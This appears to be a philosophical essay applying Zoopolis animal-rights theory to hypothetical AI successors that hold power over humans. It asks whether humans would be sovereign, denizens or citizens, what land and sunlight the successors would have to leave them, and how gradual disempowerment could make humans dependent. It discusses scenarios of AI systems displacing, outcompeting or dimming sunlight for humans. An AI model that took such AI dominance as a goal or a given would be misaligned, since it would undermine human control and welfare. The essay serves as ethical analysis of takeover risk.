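Successors might restrict humans in order to protect animals, a reason that does not depend on superior intelligence. A defender of animal rights would find it hard to object if successors closed slaughterhouses, because the successors would be defending third parties. But this reason applies only while the harm continues, so it would permit successors to close the slaughterhouses in Ohio but not to remove the state's residents and take their land.

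### How a superintelligence might regard humans

Hardly anyone has studied how AI successors would in fact see humans, which is a separate question from what they would owe humans. One exception is *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026), a paper accepted for the AGI 2026 conference. Van Belle assumes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) is conscious and holds moral beliefs. He lists eight principles it might follow and gives a confidence level for each, but acknowledges that the levels are subjective and that no empirical evidence supports the list.

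Van Belle has high confidence in a principle he calls "recurprocity". A superintelligence may expect to be surpassed one day by its own successor, and so may treat humans well in the hope that its successor will treat it well. Humans could have reasoned this way about animals but mostly have not. A superintelligence that could prevent any successor from being built would also lack this incentive. Van Belle is equally confident of a gradualist principle, on which a superintelligence gives fewer rights and resources to species with lower levels of sentience. That is close to the ranking that the argument from superior beings is meant to refute. Since he expects both principles to hold, his list gives little idea of what humans would receive. He has low confidence that more sentient beings will be more moral, partly because power corrupts.

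Van Belle is also highly confident of an insurance principle, under which a superintelligence would preserve older species in case they have qualities it cannot reproduce, such as some kinds of human experience. This would be a reason to keep humanity in existence, but only a weak reason to protect any particular human. A few thousand people on a well-run reserve might be enough to preserve those qualities, and the principle would not forbid removing everyone else.

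Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence might judge humanity by its conduct. His sample scorecard rates humans well for the money they have invested in AI and badly for the quality of its governance and for using it in war and fraud. He also expects a superintelligence to make finer moral distinctions than humans do, and so to judge individuals separately from the species. Better behaviour now might well make successors more favourably disposed later, and it would be worth having anyway. But basing rights on such a score would leave out people who have done nothing yet, such as newborns, who have the same basic rights as everyone else under the theory in *Zoopolis*.

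## Would humans be sovereign neighbours, resident outsiders or fellow citizens of AI successors?

Humans would have the same basic rights however they lived under AI successors, but their territorial and social rights would depend on their relationship with the successors. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) illustrate this with wolves and dogs in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*. Dogs are domesticated wolves and have the same moral status, yet people owe dogs care that they do not owe wolves.

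Someone who accepts everything in *Zoopolis* still has to work out whether humans would live apart from their AI successors as wolves do from us, beside them as crows do, or in their care as dogs do.

### What each status requires and provides

Sovereign communities live separately and look after themselves, and outsiders should deal with them through a kind of diplomacy. In the essay on their 2025 book, Donaldson and Kymlicka say that wild animals in places such as deserts, boreal forests and the ocean have little day-to-day contact with people and do not see themselves as sharing a community with them. Many wild animals also avoid people. A sovereign community's territory need not be pristine, since a warming climate affects even the ocean.

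Denizens live in the same place as the stronger society but do not take part in its cooperation. Some liminal animals move into cities for food and warmth, and others because they have lost their habitat. Brown rats and house mice live only around human buildings, so a group can rely heavily on what the stronger party builds without being its fellow citizen.

Denizens have a secure right to stay, to use the place, and to live free of violence. Donaldson and Kymlicka's home city of Kingston, in Canada, would not be allowed to build a highway that endangered its coyotes or cut them off from food and water. But it could scare coyotes away from people, and it would have no duty to help raise their young or give them rewarding things to do. Denizens must coordinate with the others who use the place and help keep it sustainable. In the interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka compares denizens to migrant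 workers, foreign visitors and the Amish, and accepts that some may come to want citizenship.

According to Kymlicka and Donaldson, domesticated animals qualify as citizens because people took them out of the wild, bred them to depend on human care, put them to work, and closed off any immediate way back. The closest human parallel is slavery. Justice required full membership for freed slaves and their descendants in the society that had enslaved them, not sending them to Africa. Citizens must also be able to trust, communicate and cooperate with one another at close quarters, as people can with dogs but not with spitting cobras.

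Citizenship carries the most rights and duties of the three statuses. Animal citizens would have rights to residence, health care, safe work and retirement, and to protection from fires and floods as well as from people. Their interests would also count when society defined the common good and made its rules. In return, they would have a duty to be civil, as when a dog learns not to bite or jump up at people, and a duty to contribute in ways that suit them. Kymlicka and Donaldson give the example of sheep that graze around solar panels.

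Citizens therefore have to accept socialisation into common norms. Some animal advocates think that training dogs like this is oppressive. Kymlicka and Donaldson reply that every cooperative group, including a wolf pack, socialises its members. They object only to norms that keep some members from flourishing. They think present norms do this, because people punish animals for small inconveniences and ignore the far greater burdens they place on animals.

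### Humans on an Earth that runs without AI

If the successors lived mostly in space, and people on Earth grew their own food, ran their own hospitals and governed themselves without AI, those people would meet the test for sovereignty fairly easily. They would not have to live simply, and could have power stations as long as they ran them themselves.

Unlike wild animals such as otters, which keep away from people, many humans would seek out the successors for cures, knowledge or trade. They could do this without losing their sovereignty, because people can say that they want to live separately while continuing to trade. Kymlicka thinks that sovereignty gives a community a secure basis for negotiating trade and assistance.

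Trade could still undermine a separate life over time. A country that bought all its medicines from the successors for fifty years might close its own factories and stop training pharmacists, even though it remained formally independent.

### Humans amid an AI economy they take no part in

Now suppose that the successors' factories, power lines and data centres cover most of Ohio. People live in the towns between them, where they farm, teach and trade with one another. The successors don't need these people's labour, and the people don't use the successors' services. The people would be denizens, at least as things stood.

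The successors could not dam the river above a town or cut its only road to the hospital. They could fence off a substation and sound an alarm at anyone who climbed in. They would not have to provide the town with teachers or doctors.

Denizens can still govern themselves. Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish governing a society from governing a place, and cite indigenous treaties such as the Two Row Wampum, under which separate peoples care for land they share. The people of Ohio could run their own courts and schools while making decisions about rivers and roads jointly with the successors.

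However, the comparison with city crows is too favourable to the successors, because crows often move into cities that people have already built, whereas the successors would have built around people who already lived there. Donaldson and Kymlicka count animals cut off by surrounding development as liminal, but they also think that people should enlarge and reconnect wild territories, partly as restitution for past injustice. By the same reasoning, residents whom the successors had surrounded would have a claim to get some land back. Otherwise the successors could reduce what they owed a sovereign people by building around it.

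The comparison also weakens for services. Donaldson and Kymlicka give denizens and sovereigns less protection than citizens largely because more protection would harm them, as a cage would harm a sparrow. Cochrane thinks all sentient animals have a right to health care, but Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that wild animals could join a public health scheme only if people trapped them, trained them, and controlled their food and movements. A person, however, can collect antibiotics from a stranger and go home, so successors who refused to supply them could not claim that the refusal was for the person's own good. They would have to justify it by membership alone, as human states often do when they exclude foreigners from public insurance. The cosmopolitan objection is stronger against that exclusion than against denying health care to sparrows.

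### Humans whose food, medicine and government depend on AI

In the third scenario, AI systems grow food, diagnose patients and run ministries, and people could not easily take these jobs back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system planning to seize power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers. This gives people spending power, and governments that depend on workers' taxes have a reason to listen to them.

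If AI could do the work better or more cheaply, that second source of influence would shrink. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent their citizens. The firms that gained most could use their wealth to shape law and public opinion in favour of further automation. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make further automation easier to introduce and harder to reverse.

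Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably on benefits or investments while having less and less say in how the economy is run. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not meet their basic needs, even though the economy was very rich.

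The loss of skills is the closest parallel with domestication. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that most domesticated animals cannot leave human society soon, partly because they have lost the traditions they would need to survive without people. Humans could lose their skills much faster, and without selective breeding, if nobody trained as a surgeon or an air traffic controller for a few decades.

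Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would run so smoothly. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do address why people would not notice and stop the process, arguing that economic power would spill over into politics and culture. That explains how resistance could fail, but it is not much evidence that resistance would fail. However, they claim only that the risk is substantial, which is compatible with much of what Jedlička says.

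*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with AI systems working alone, they may compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects people's values less well than purely human work, important decisions could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be making them.

It would be hard to say when such a society became dependent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests testing whether people can still reverse the delegation in practice, whatever rights they keep on paper. An organisation may have the legal authority and the staff to switch a system off, but no other way to do the work. Fallback systems, people who keep the expertise, and rehearsed changeover procedures would all make reversal easier. The same test could help separate the first scenario from the third.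 A country that used a great deal of AI would still be largely independent if it could hand its hospitals back to human staff within a year, but not if it had no such staff left.

### What citizenship would ask of humans

People in the third scenario would have the strongest claim to citizenship of the successors' society. They would also qualify for it, because Kymlicka and Donaldson require citizens to be able to follow shared norms, not to debate them. Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that most people usually behave decently out of habit. They use this to argue for including oxen and people with severe cognitive disabilities, but it would also protect ordinary adults whose reasoning seemed childish to the successors.

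The duty of civility would be harder to accept, because the successors might write most of the rules. They might forbid people to drive on shared roads, where human drivers would be the greatest danger. Such a rule could be fair if it also kept people safe and left them able to get around. A rule that people must live in identical blocks because such housing is easier to supply would fail Kymlicka and Donaldson's test, since it would serve only the successors' convenience.

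Kymlicka and Donaldson also show how easily the stronger party can misuse talk of membership. Bill and Lou were two oxen who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers, while still describing them as members of a community of care and respect. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused, arguing that retired oxen would go on consuming resources and producing greenhouse gases, and that the move would be too stressful for them.

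Humans could at least tell the successors that they would prefer the sanctuary. They could also take part in making the rules, whereas an animal citizen needs a human to interpret what it wants. Neither ability would help much if the successors did not listen and nobody could make them.

Human citizens might have too little work to fulfil their duty to contribute. Kymlicka and Donaldson count chronic unemployment as a form of exclusion, because people want to be useful and to become good at things. If the successors did every job better, people with food, housing and excellent medicine could still lack something they are owed as citizens. The successors might then have to keep real jobs open to people even if this was less efficient, though the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would discourage them from doing so.

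### What if humans made themselves dependent?

Donaldson and Kymlicka object to making others dependent, not to dependence itself, so they judge a change largely by whether it leaves someone more or less restricted than before. They borrow the idea of moving towards a "less restrictive environment" from the disability movement. A sanctuary is less restrictive than a factory farm, so a pig moved there can start to choose her own company and perhaps find her own food. But it would restrict a wild boar more than life in the wild, and over time it would make him dependent.

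An AI hospital could similarly give people more freedom or make them dependent. It would give them more freedom in a town that had lost its last doctor. But if the successors offered free AI hospitals to a country with good doctors, and its medical schools closed for lack of students, the successors might be inducing dependence even though each patient was better off. The philosopher Edmundson notes in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?* that Donaldson and Kymlicka must mean lifelong dependence, because all children begin life dependent and it is not wrong to have children.

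On Kulveit and colleagues' account, however, companies, governments and consumers would have made humans dependent, rather than the successors. They would have done so gradually, through their purchases, and much of it before the successors came to power. Humans would therefore have helped cause their own dependence, unlike cows, which did not design the dairy farm.

Edmundson argues that the real test for citizenship in *Zoopolis* is whether people have bred a species to depend on them. The animals' special rights then look like compensation for a wrong, and he asks why Donaldson and Kymlicka bring in citizenship instead of arguing directly from the wrong to a duty to make up for it. If he is right, humans who had made themselves dependent could not claim compensation from AI successors that had done nothing to cause that dependence.

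But a child does not have to be wronged first to have rights in a community. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that everyone born or adopted into a community has a right to education, health care and the protection of its laws, and that the state must step in if the parents fail. On this view, people born into a world run by AI would be members of it from birth, even if their grandparents had acted foolishly. The grandparents themselves might have had little choice, if firms that declined to automate went bankrupt.

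Successors that found humans already dependent could later become responsible for keeping them that way, because they would control whether people could become less dependent. Kymlicka and Donaldson think that domesticated animals should be able to explore partial exits from life with humans. They expect that most horses would choose to spend more time with other horses, while many dogs would choose to stay close to people. This suggests that successors should help people who wanted to relearn farming or run their own hospitals. If they blocked this because dependent humans were easier to manage, they would be responsible for the continued dependence.

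Successors could not force people out, either. Kymlicka and Donaldson object to a Dutch project that forced a breed of cattle to live wild, because citizens have a right to remain. Successors would be doing something similar if they cut off food and medicine to people who could no longer produce their own, and then declared them sovereign.

Humans could also reasonably say that they were the original citizens and that the successors had joined them. In the third scenario, the courts, hospitals and cities would be human creations that the successors had come to run. If a country hired foreigners to fill every post in its civil service, its people would not become guests of the civil servants. Domesticated animals such as cows have no such claim, because people brought them into a society that people had founded.

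### Should duties differ so much between groups?

Edmundson also doubts that domestication can justify owing so much more to animals people have bred for their own use than to wild animals they have driven to the edge of extinction, always at least negligently and often on purpose. In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka say it is unclear whether today's sperm whales have been harmed by the killing of their ancestors. Edmundson thinks the same could be said of Doberman Pinschers, whose ancestors people bred as property.

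To restate the objection for humans, suppose that the successors' factories drove one group of people into the hills, where they survived on their own, while another group came to rely on the successors for everything. The theory would seem to give the first group sovereignty over its territory and the second group medical care, even if the first had suffered the greater wrong. The people in the hills would have a claim to restitution, but Edmundson could ask why it should not include medical care.

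Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that each group should get what it needs to flourish, given its abilities, way of life and relations with the stronger society. This standard works well for wolves and dogs, which now need different things, but less well for two groups of humans, who have much the same needs and could live well under any of the three statuses.

Because humans can move between ways of life, it seems they should have a large say in which status they hold, though not the only say. The people in the hills might prefer their border to the hospital. But Edmundson points out that a Bostonian who has lived in London for years and has many British friends has no right to demand British nationality, and he asks why a Boston terrier should have a better claim. Humans who had always lived apart from the successors would be in much the same position. They could ask to join the successors'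 society but probably not insist on it.

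## What would AI successors have to leave to humans, and what harms would they have to avoid?

If humans lived apart from their AI successors and governed themselves, the successors would owe them roughly what *Zoopolis* argues humans owe wild animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka devote a chapter to these duties and list the main ones again in their reply to critics, where they call the curbs on human expansion "immediate and drastic".

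### The duties and their counterparts

Each of these duties has a counterpart for AI successors. The counterparts are inferences from the theory.

- Humans may not extend buildings, roads or mines any further into wild territory. Successors could not put new data centres or mines where people live, even if they would make far better use of the land.
- The human population may grow only as far as people can manage sustainably on land they have already developed. Successors that run as software might copy themselves in minutes, so this limit could matter more for them than for humans. They could make as many copies as their existing sites could run, but running out of room would not entitle them to Ohio.
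- Humans must stop pollution and other harmful effects from crossing into wild territory, including the effects of climate change. A factory that successors built in an empty desert would break the equivalent duty if it dried up a river that people downstream drank from.
- Humans must share risks fairly with wild animals. People put up with motorways that kill some of them every year, partly because the same people drive on them, whereas a deer gets nothing from the road that kills it. If successors flew heavy freight over a town, they would have to make the flights very safe or give the people underneath some of the benefit.
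- Humans must compensate wild animals for direct and indirect harm. Donaldson and Kymlicka want refuges to care for the many animals that human activity injures. Successors would similarly owe treatment to people hurt by their machines, even if those people had no general claim on the successors' hospitals.
- Humans must remedy historical injustices. Successors that had already driven people off their land would owe them some form of restitution, which might include returning the land.
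- Humans must leave room for animals to move. Besides corridors, Kymlicka suggests international commons in the interview with GBS Schweiz. Humans would need open sea lanes and air routes, because few countries could feed and equip themselves if the successors closed the oceans.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also want institutions to represent wild animals whenever human decisions affect them. Humans could represent themselves, so the successors would have to hear from them before building something large in orbit, for example.

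If there were many successors, they might also have to restrain one another. Hooley thinks talk of sovereignty obscures this kind of duty. A successor that never crossed the human border would still have to help stop others from doing so, just as a government that doesn't hunt elephants still has to deal with poachers.

### Where would the border run?

Donaldson and Kymlicka take the land that people have developed so far as their baseline. They argue that humans must respect the animals already living in the wilderness and learn to live better on "the sites we already occupy". People may therefore stay in Chicago, although animals lived there first.

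This baseline could either confine AI successors to the sites they occupy now or keep them out of the places that human lives depend on. The choice makes little difference for humans and wild animals, because animals live in nearly every place that people have not developed, from the Sahara to the deep sea. It would make an enormous difference for successors and humans, because most of the universe appears to be uninhabited.

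Confining successors to their present sites would be easier to check, since satellite photographs would show whether a data centre had spread. But the result would depend heavily on when the limit was set. If successors occupied 1% of Ohio in one year and 60% twenty years later, a limit set in the later year would let them keep nearly everything they had taken. Successors who knew a limit was coming would have a reason to build quickly. The duty to remedy past injustice would correct some of this, though the theory is rather unclear about how long claims to a remedy last.

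Protecting the places that human lives depend on fits the argument for sovereignty better, since sovereignty is meant to protect a way of life that needs a particular territory. However, somebody would have to decide which places people depend on, and the successors would have an interest in a short list. They could hardly leave out farmland, rivers and fishing grounds, but they could more easily dispute a forest that people visit twice a year, or unused land that a larger population might need in a century. Because a ban on any further expansion leaves less to the successors' judgement, it may be the better practical rule on Earth, even if dependence is the better reason for it.

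The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about space. Successors confined to their present sites could not use Mars at all. If they only had to avoid the places that human lives depend on, they could mine all of it, because they would displace nobody. Kymlicka's objection to treating wild land as *terra nullius* does not apply to Mars, which has no inhabitants as far as anyone knows, so it is hard to see whom a ban on mining there would protect.

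The theory gives little support to humans who hope to settle Mars one day, since Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that humans have a right to spread over the entire globe, let alone beyond it. Humans would have a stronger claim to a town they had already built there, because its residents would depend on it. The limit on expansion is a real loss for humans, because almost all the matter and energy in the universe lies outside the places where they live.

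The duty not to cause harm across borders would still limit what successors did in space. Nobody lives on the Moon, but dismantling it would harm people on Earth, because it raises most of the tides that estuaries and coastal fisheries depend on. Successors that used up Mars would also gain no claim to Earth. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the philosopher John Rawls's principle that no society may recklessly exhaust its own resources and then lay claim to a neighbour's.

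### The sunlight that reaches Earth

Sunlight is a useful test, because leaving humans enough of it would cost successors very little and taking it could do humans great harm.

Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and successors that left this light alone could still use all the rest. The Sun shines in every direction, so by the time its light reaches Earth, it is spread over a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius. Earth blocks a disc of that light 6,371 kilometres in radius, and dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives the fraction.

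If the successors built solar collectors in space that passed in front of the Sun often enough to dim sunlight at Earth by 1%, they would have taken about one part in 220 billion of the Sun's output. A planet's temperature in kelvin varies roughly with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs, so 1% less light lowers it by about 0.25%. Earth radiates to space like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so it would cool by roughly 0.6 °C before feedbacks.

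If the dimming lasted, feedbacks would probably make the eventual cooling two or three times as large. Snow and ice would spread and reflect more light, and colder air would hold less water vapour, which traps heat. Even half a degree of cooling can do a lot of damage. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 briefly cooled the world by about that much, and harvests failed in parts of Europe and New England the following summer.

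The successors in this example would not have landed on Earth or taken anything from its surface. Neither a rule against invasion nor a rule that left them free to use uninhabited space would stop them. But like the town that diverts the water upstream of a marsh, they would break the duty not to cause harm across borders.

Successors could also break this duty by heating the planet without leaving their own sites. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If reactors on those sites released another 1,200 terawatts as heat, about sixty times humanity's present energy use, Earth would warm by the same 0.6 °C before feedbacks. Successors would therefore need limits on what they release as well as on the area they occupy.

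Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argued in a 2024 essay that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because Earth receives so little of the Sun's output. He compares this hope to expecting a man with $170 billion to give someone $77, which is about the same fraction. The man would hardly notice the loss, but he would still need a reason to give the money away.

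Yudkowsky may be right in predicting what a superintelligence would want, but his argument does not settle what it would owe humans. A billionaire may refuse to give a stranger $77, but he has to return $77 that he took from the stranger's bank account. If humans have a right to the conditions that keep their territory habitable, leaving Earth its sunlight is closer to not taking the money than to giving it away. The small amount matters to the duty in one respect, because successors with the rest of the Sun's output could not claim that they needed Earth's share to survive.

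### A place or a share?

*Zoopolis* supports a human claim to the light that falls on Earth, but not to a proportion of everything the Sun produces. The Spanish hogfish needs its reef, and a guaranteed percentage of the Caribbean would not help it if the reef were dead. Similarly, 1% of the Sun's output would be 22 million times what Earth receives, but if it came as electricity from collectors near Mercury, it would not ripen wheat in Ohio.

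A claim to an equal share could also shrink. If 8 billion humans and 8 trillion successors had equal claims to Earth's land, humans would be entitled to about 0.1% of it, or roughly 150,000 square kilometres, about the area of Illinois. The successors could reduce that share further by copying themselves. Under a right to place, what humans may keep does not depend on the number of outsiders.

But a right to place would not grow as the successors became richer. If they spread to a thousand other stars, an equal share of their resources might make every human very rich, whereas a right to place would still give humans only Earth. Anyone who thinks wealth should be divided equally will think this is too little.

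The theory bases claims to a share of a society's benefits on membership. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026), in *Scale Political*, hold that domesticated animals are owed a fair share of the benefits of human society. By the same reasoning, humans who belonged to the successors' society could claim part of its wealth. A sovereign people living apart could claim compensation for harm and fair terms of trade, but probably not a share of the successors' other income, such as profits from mining Mars. Humans may therefore be materially better off as citizens than as a sovereign people.

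### Would free movement be fairer?

Cochrane would give territory less importance. He argues that every sentient animal has a right to safe and secure residency. For a pet dog, this means a home with people, while for other animals it means a protected forest or a tract of wilderness. He treats such rights as *prima facie*, meaning other considerations can outweigh them, so he weighs interests case by case.

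Donaldson and Kymlicka read Cochrane as also holding that everyone has a right to move anywhere, because no group may keep others out of its territory. He does not state such a right in the paper they are answering. In later work he defends free movement, but denies that it would let humans seize and destroy animals' living space.

If a right to move anywhere extended to AI successors, they could come to Ohio and humans could go wherever the successors were. When successors wanted a farm, somebody would weigh their interests against the farmer's. This would have some advantages for humans, who would have as good a claim as anyone to enter Mars, which a right to place does not give them. Humans would also keep their individual rights to a secure home, so the successors could not simply push them into the sea.

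Donaldson and Kymlicka call free movement a "suspiciously convenient theory" for humans, because humans are keen to spread out and use the resources they find. Under it, wild animals would gain a right to enter human settlements, which most of them avoid, and lose the right to keep settlers out. This would do little for the swift fox, which is adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan, or for the hogfish.

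Humans might get an even worse bargain from the successors. Machines could work on the sea floor, in Antarctica or on Mercury, where an unprotected human would soon die. Both would have the same right to move, but only the successors could make much use of it. Weighing interests would not reliably protect humans either. Each person's interest in a secure home would count, but it might be weighed against the interests of trillions of successors who all want more computing power. Cochrane does not propose simply adding up interests, but a right that depends on how they balance is less secure when the other side is so large.

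Donaldson and Kymlicka are a little unfair to Cochrane on this point. To show how weak his safeguards are, they quote him as protecting wild animals' interests where this is not "particularly onerous" for humans. But Cochrane used that phrase about health care, such as treating a waterhole to save animals from a painful death, not about land.

A theory can be convenient for somebody and still be true. A right to place is convenient for whoever already holds the land, so successors could accuse humans who claimed it of favoring a convenient theory. That accusation would be weaker if those humans, like Donaldson and Kymlicka, also accepted the limit the right sets on their own expansion.

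A right to place is compatible with caring about outsiders. Donaldson and Kymlicka favour rooted cosmopolitanism, the view that everyone's interests matter wherever they live, and that one of those interests is belonging to a community that controls its own territory. Humans would therefore have to take the successors' interests seriously too, and could not claim more land than they needed just to keep the successors off it.

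### Sharing land with the successors

A community can have a right to stay in a place without having the whole place to itself. *The territorial rights of wild animals* (Castello, 2026) defends such a right for mule deer in Wyoming. Older deer teach younger ones how to find food, raise their young safely and return to calving grounds the herd has used for generations. This knowledge would be much less useful elsewhere. Castello concludes that the deer have a right to live on this land, use its resources and control their own lives. In Castello's view, people need not leave, but they should judge roads, fences, housing and energy projects partly by their effects on the deer.

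Donaldson and Kymlicka now put more weight on sharing. In their 2026 article, they argue that no group may enclose shared land for itself. They draw on the Two Row Wampum and on the Dish with One Spoon, a treaty between the Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe peoples under which everyone in the Great Lakes region eats from the same dish and must leave others enough to live on. They still accept special claims to particular places.

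Donaldson and Kymlicka's main example is the Frontenac Arch, a strip of rocky land that joins the Canadian Shield to the Adirondack mountains in New York. Moose and wolves travel along it, millions of migrating birds stop there, and many species may need it to move north as the climate warms. Canada's busiest transport routes cut across it, and the Canadian government plans a high-speed railway that would cross it too. No wolf pack, beaver family or small town has the power to insist that the railway leave the route open. Donaldson and Kymlicka would give that power to a political community made up of everyone who lives there, human and animal, alongside the communities' own governments.

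If humans and successors shared land in this way, the successors would not have to stay out of Ohio altogether. Suppose they wanted to run a power line across its farmland. If Ohioans had exclusive sovereignty, they could refuse for any reason. If the two sides shared authority, they would have to agree on a route that let the farms keep working. If an official weighed the interests case by case, the farmers could lose their land whenever the successors' need was great enough.

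Sharing may be the most realistic of these arrangements where successors and humans already live close together, and it would use land better than a border that kept out even harmless projects. But it could gradually wear away a human territory. One power line might leave every farm working, but fifty would not. A joint authority would have to judge each new line together with all the earlier ones. The older rule in *Zoopolis*, which bans further expansion outright, would be cruder but harder for successors to get around one project at a time.

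## Would human societies pass the test of competence set for wild animals?

AI successors that accepted a human right to territory might still refuse to let humans govern it. They could think humans ran their affairs too badly to be left in charge, as outside powers sometimes think of a country whose government has collapsed. Critics of *Zoopolis* say much the same about wild animals, and humans could borrow some of Donaldson and Kymlicka's replies.

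*Zoopolis* makes competence a requirement for sovereignty. A passage that Horta quotes describes a competent community as one that can respond to the challenges it faces and give its members a social setting in which to grow and flourish. This doesn't require a government, so a caribou herd that finds its winter pasture and raises its calves can pass. But Horta points out that Donaldson and Kymlicka never specify how successfully a community must meet its challenges, and most of the dispute is about this.

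Donaldson and Kymlicka admit that a human community would look like a failed state if it could not keep its members from starving or being killed. They think wild communities are different, because hunger and predators "frame the challenges" that these communities have to meet. A fishing village on a rough coast may lose a boat every winter, but nobody concludes that it is badly run, because storms are part of the problem the villagers have to solve, as wolves are for caribou.

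### The failed state objection

According to the failed state objection, wild animals solve that problem so badly that their communities cannot claim sovereignty.

Part of the case is biological. The terms "r-selected", for species with many young, and "K-selected", for species with few, come from an equation that ecologists use for population growth:

growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they would multiply with unlimited room, and K is the number their habitat can support. A small population grows at almost the full rate r, but growth falls to zero as N approaches K. Births then only replace deaths, so a species that produces thousands of young loses nearly all of them.

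Horta argues that Donaldson and Kymlicka mistake the survival of animal populations for the success of individual animals. There are trout in the river every year, but nearly every trout that hatches dies young. He concludes that most wild animals live in "irretrievably failed states". When a human state collapses, outsiders can try to restore the earlier order, but trout have no better past to restore because most of their young have always died.

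Mannino thinks this shifts the burden of proof, so we should presume wild communities incompetent until somebody shows otherwise. If almost everyone in a large human population died painfully soon after birth, he says, calling it a failed state would not be controversial, and nobody would excuse the deaths as a defining feature of the context. He doubts that even lions would pass, since only about two of a lioness's 20 cubs grow up to breed.

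Cormier and Rossi give figures for mammals that have few young:

- In the Serengeti, predators kill the equivalent of 51% to 82% of the 73,000 to 86,000 Thomson's gazelles that join the population each year. That is somewhere between 37,000 and 71,000 gazelles.
- At Gombe in Tanzania, chimpanzees kill 15% to 35% of the red colobus monkeys each year. If the risk were the same every year, a colobus would have a 44% chance of escaping the chimpanzees for five years at the lower rate, and a 12% chance at the higher one.

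The gazelle percentages are shares of the newcomers, not of the whole herd, so they sound a little worse than they are. The colobus figures are shares of the whole population and include only deaths caused by chimpanzees.

Cormier and Rossi then distinguish two standards of competence. Under the lenient one, a community is competent if it protects its members from permanent catastrophe, but it may also be competent without doing so if it does well enough in circumstances it can't change. Under the strict one, a community must be able to protect its members from permanent catastrophe to be competent. Donaldson and Kymlicka need the lenient standard. Cormier and Rossi think we would apply the strict one to humans, for example to a state that could not stop a long campaign of genocide, and they see no good reason to judge animals differently.

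### Rabbit Isle and Husbandria

Milburn (2015), in *Rabbits, stoats and the predator problem*, makes the same point with two imaginary cases. Rabbit Isle was the tip of a peninsula until the sea cut it off, leaving a population of rabbits and a family of stoats on it. The island has enough grass for the rabbits and enough rabbits for the stoats, so neither group dies out. The local people are fond of the rabbits and camp on the island to watch them, but take care not to interfere.

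Husbandria is a hypothetical human country with the same structure. Many farmers live there peacefully but in constant fear of marauders, who live entirely by raiding farms and killing the people on them. The farmers can't fight back, and nearly all of them die violently, but there are always more farmers. If there is a government, it can't stop the killing. Milburn thinks other countries would be appalled and would declare Husbandria a failed state.

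Everything Donaldson and Kymlicka say in defence of wild communities also seems true of Husbandria. Raids are a defining feature of life there, the farmers might even accept them philosophically, and the population survives from one generation to the next. Milburn can't see how any of this would excuse Rabbit Isle if it doesn't excuse Husbandria.

The objection doesn't by itself imply that anyone should remove the stoats. Horta uses it to argue for much more intervention in nature, but Milburn accepts it and still opposes policing predators, for reasons unrelated to competence.

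### The replies, and how well they work

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that every society fails some tests. Honduras has a much higher murder rate than Japan, but that does not entitle Japan to take over Honduras. The international community normally considers intervening only in cases of genocide, ethnic cleansing and other massive abuses.

Zoopolis lists in a footnote what outsiders should consider besides the number of victims. They should ask whether a state is attacking its own people or merely failing to protect them, whether it has been grossly negligent, and whether the people would welcome help. They should also ask whether they could end the abuse without destroying the society. The United Nations estimates that some 200 million women are missing from the world, mostly in India and China, because of infanticide, neglect, trafficking and sex-selective abortion. Nobody proposes to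 invade either country, partly because these practices are so embedded in daily life that outsiders could hardly change them.

The example of India supports caution about invading, but it's weaker evidence about competence, because an invasion would be a disaster whether the country was governed well or badly.

Cormier and Rossi answer that the difference in degree matters. In 2012 Honduras had about 90 murders per 100,000 people (0.09%), one of the highest rates in the world. A red colobus at Gombe was roughly 170 to 390 times as likely to be killed by chimpanzees in a given year as a Honduran was to be murdered. They also point out that Honduras could adopt better policies within a reasonable time, perhaps with foreign aid, while trout will not start caring for their young.

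Donaldson and Kymlicka also argue that predators kill out of necessity. An orca has to kill to live, so orcas and seals are outside the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which beings can respect one another's claims and still survive. The orca therefore does the seal no wrong. In their view, we should accept predation as a given in wild animals' lives for the foreseeable future, because a theory of justice for wild animals has to start from the animals as they are.

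This defends the orca well, but it is less clear whether it also defends the community to which both animals are supposed to belong. Milburn reports Per-Anders Svärd's argument that, on the usual theory, states exist to get people out of a war of all against all. If the members of a community can't both survive and treat one another justly, that looks like evidence that their state has failed. Cormier and Rossi add that the prey can suffer a catastrophe even if nobody has wronged them, as earthquake victims do.

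In correspondence with Milburn, Donaldson objected that his comparison is unfair, because in Husbandria humans kill humans, while the stoats kill another species. Milburn replies that many fish eat their own young and that male lions kill cubs fathered by other males. He also finds the distinction odd in a theory that otherwise gives species little weight. *Zoopolis* expects people to teach their dogs to respect other citizens of every species, so it can hardly treat killing between species as a lesser problem in the wild.

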